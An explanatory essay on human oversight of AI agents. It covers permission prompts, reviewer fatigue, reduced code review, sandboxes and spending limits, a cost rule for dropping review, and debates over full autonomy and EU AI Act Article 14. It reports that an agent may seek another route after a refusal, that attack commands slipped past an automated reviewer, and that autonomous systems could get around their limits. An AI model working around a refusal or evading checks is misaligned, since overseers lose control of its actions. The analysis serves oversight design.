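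Users can't always tell from a permission request what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

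*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects other remedies, mostly from research on earlier kinds of automation. Software can group related actions into one review, or ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Employers can rotate reviewers and plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them. The shop could put one wrong refund in the approval queue each week, with the payment switched off. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff instead of improving the process.

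### Why reviewers miss errors in finished work

A person reviewing finished work can take their time, but they may not know where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants still missed the error in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

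Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors on the task right after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers' alertness is less reliable after a run of good results.

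A better display may not help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web agent that listed its actions in detail. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another small group of people found errors faster with this display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

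### When agents write faster than people can review

Even a good reviewer has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output, measured in *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, per engineer. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, but can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

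The company kept up with the growing number of pull requests by letting more of them skip human review rather than by making reviewers faster. Pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

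The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. Perhaps the missing human reviews had prevented few serious mistakes, or automated reviewers caught those mistakes. But reverts are a weak measure of quality. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. People who look at less of the code may also discover fewer mistakes to revert. The study is good evidence that human review had become the bottleneck, but much weaker evidence that the company could safely do without it.

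Human review has become lighter elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. Comments also fell on changes without detectable AI use, to 46% of the early 2024 rate.

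### Protection that works when nobody is watching

The simplest protection that needs no reviewer is to give the agent fewer permissions, such as access to orders but not to payments.

An isolated environment, or *sandbox*, protects live systems in a similar way. The shop's programming agent can work on a copy of the software with invented customer data, so the worst it can do is ruin the copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do.

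Spending limits cap the loss when an agent has access to money. The payment software could cap each refund at the price paid and stop all refunds once the day's total reaches £500. The daily limit matters because an agent could stay under the limit for each refund and still pay the same customer 20 times.

Backups and undo limit the damage from a mistake, provided the agent can't delete the backups too. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task allows. The shop could hold refunds for an hour before paying them. Undo can't help with a leak, though, because the owner can't take back her customer list once a stranger has seen it.

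None of these measures can prevent a permitted action that is a bad idea, such as a £40 refund to the wrong customer. Automated reviewers are meant to catch such actions, and Anthropic's blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked it with commands designed to get through. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

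The experiment also suggests how much a person adds to such a check. The automated reviewer let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests a day might well do better than these testers, who had to click through many routine ones.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents often look for another route after a refusal. If the owner refuses a refund because she suspects fraud, the agent might offer the customer store credit instead. Besides refusing the refund, she needs to block other ways of compensating the customer, for example by freezing the order.

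### A rule for dropping review

The owner can stop reviewing a kind of job when review costs more than it saves, which is when

failure rate × share of failures review would catch × cost of a failure < cost of review

Suppose a review costs $10, the agent fails at 5% of jobs, and review catches 80% of the failures. Review then prevents a failure in 4% of jobs, so it saves money only if the average failure costs more than $10 / 0.04 = $250. If the average failure costs $100,000, dropping review saves money only when the failure rate is below 10 / (0.8 × 100,000) = 0.0125%, or one job in 8,000.

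The share that review catches is easy to overestimate. With the same $10 cost and 5% failure rate, the break-even loss changes as follows.

| Share of failures review catches | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| 80% | $250 |
| 39%, as for the hidden errors in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues | $507 |
| 13.6%, as for the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test | $1,471 |
| 5%, as for testers after 50 requests | $4,000 |

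Approving a command takes seconds and costs far less than $10, so the last two rows only illustrate how quickly poor review loses its value. They also show that the rule makes dropping review easier to justify when the reviewer is worse, even though the agent is no safer. If a type of failure is expensive, it is better to improve or replace the check.

The rule also doesn't determine whether to use the agent at all. If the agent fails at 5% of jobs and each failure costs $100,000, review that catches 80% of failures still leaves an expected loss of $1,000 per job, so the owner should probably do that job another way.

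The limits in the previous section help because they reduce the cost of a failure. If the payment software caps each refund at $50 and daily limits prevent repeats, a wrong refund costs far less than $250, and spending $10 to review every refund makes no sense. The owner can then drop that review even if the agent hasn't improved. She might keep reviewing changes to the live payment system, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

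Reviewers also sometimes refuse good work. In Yan's experiment, the group that approved or refused every action blocked about 6% of the actions the task required.

### Disasters, copies and other people

The rule uses an average cost, which rare disasters can dominate. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $20 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $1,020, but an owner who has seen 100 failures has a 90% chance of having seen only $20 ones. In that case, she would estimate the average at $20 and drop review. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt her, even the correct average understates the problem, because she couldn't make up the loss on later jobs.

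Very low failure rates are also hard to verify. Showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 8,000 trials takes about 24,000. Few shops could run that many, so when a failure could cause a very large loss, limiting the damage is more practical than proving that the agent almost never fails.

Copies of an agent can all fail in the same way. If 1,000 refunds each have an independent 5% chance of going wrong, about 50 will. If they all depend on the same reading of a policy, there could instead be a 5% chance that all 1,000 go wrong. The expected number is the same, but the owner could face 1,000 bad refunds at once. However, shared errors make checking a sample more effective, because looking at one refund before releasing the rest could expose a mistake that affects the whole batch.

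The losses from a failure also include harm to outsiders such as the courier's driver, whoever is legally liable, though the owner may count only her own. Even if she includes that harm, an average can hide that she gets the savings while he bears the risk.

Finally, dropping review can make it harder to bring back. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators with less practice just when they need skill to deal with its failures. If nobody at the shop handles a difficult refund for a year, the staff may be worse at spotting a bad one. Having them do some refunds by hand would take a little time and keep them in practice.

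### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans should always keep some control over AI agents. It defines a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. This is the highest of five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.

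They assume that people give up control as a system moves up this scale. At the middle level, the model chooses which tool to use but people decide what the tools do. At the top, the system can create new abilities for itself. This describes the software fairly, but people can grant control over one thing and keep it over another. For example, an agent may be allowed to write any code inside a sandbox but be unable to send an email.

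They then argue that risk grows with the control people give up. A chatbot can only give a wrong answer, but an agent can act on one, and later steps can compound the error. An agent with more access can also leak more private data and gives attackers more to exploit. Critics can reply that people make errors too. If a tired reviewer approves 95% of dangerous commands, replacing that reviewer with a good automated check reduces both human control and risk. So removing human approval doesn't always raise risk, though it probably does when nothing replaces the reviewer.

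The premise specific to full autonomy is that a system able to write and run any code could get around the limits people set, with consequences that could include deaths. This is the best reason for treating the top level differently, but it is much weaker for agents in bounded tasks, where software outside the model enforces the limits. The shop's overnight programming agent writes and runs new code for eight hours, but it works on a copy and can't release anything. It fits the short description of the top level in the paper's table, "creates & executes new code", but not the fuller definition, because it can't go beyond its limits. The paper accepts semi-autonomous systems, so it allows for this one.

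Mitchell and colleagues also find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would outweigh these harms, though they accept that agents can become more helpful and efficient as they gain autonomy. Human review is expensive, and an agent defending a network against an attack may have only seconds to respond. But a company can get much of the saving in money and time from limited autonomy. For example, it could let the agent disconnect a suspicious computer immediately, which staff can reverse, but require approval to delete the computer's contents.

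Supporters of full autonomy also hope that very capable systems could offset human irrationality or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even then. That seems right as long as nobody can show that such a system would stay within acceptable limits, but this judgement rests on present evidence and doesn't prove that the benefits could never justify giving up control.

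Their example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realised there was no attack. The incident is a strong argument against letting one computer start a war. People caught the error because they had independent evidence to check, which someone who approves an agent's action from the agent's own summary usually lacks.

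Mitchell and colleagues (2026) address that weakness. They argue that using agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires, so keeping a person involved isn't enough. They give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt as they did to search engines. One is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. The other is that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reason is more convincing, since some people may learn to supervise well even while the tools change.

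### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and in judging people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

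The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a company could meet the requirement by monitoring them and being able to intervene, if that is adequate for the risk involved. It would be hard to defend this oversight as effective if nobody had time to use the stop button.

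These duties don't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the EU published an amending law on 24 July 2026 that extended the deadlines, partly to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Even then, Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund agent, but an agent the owner used to rank job applicants would usually count as high-risk.
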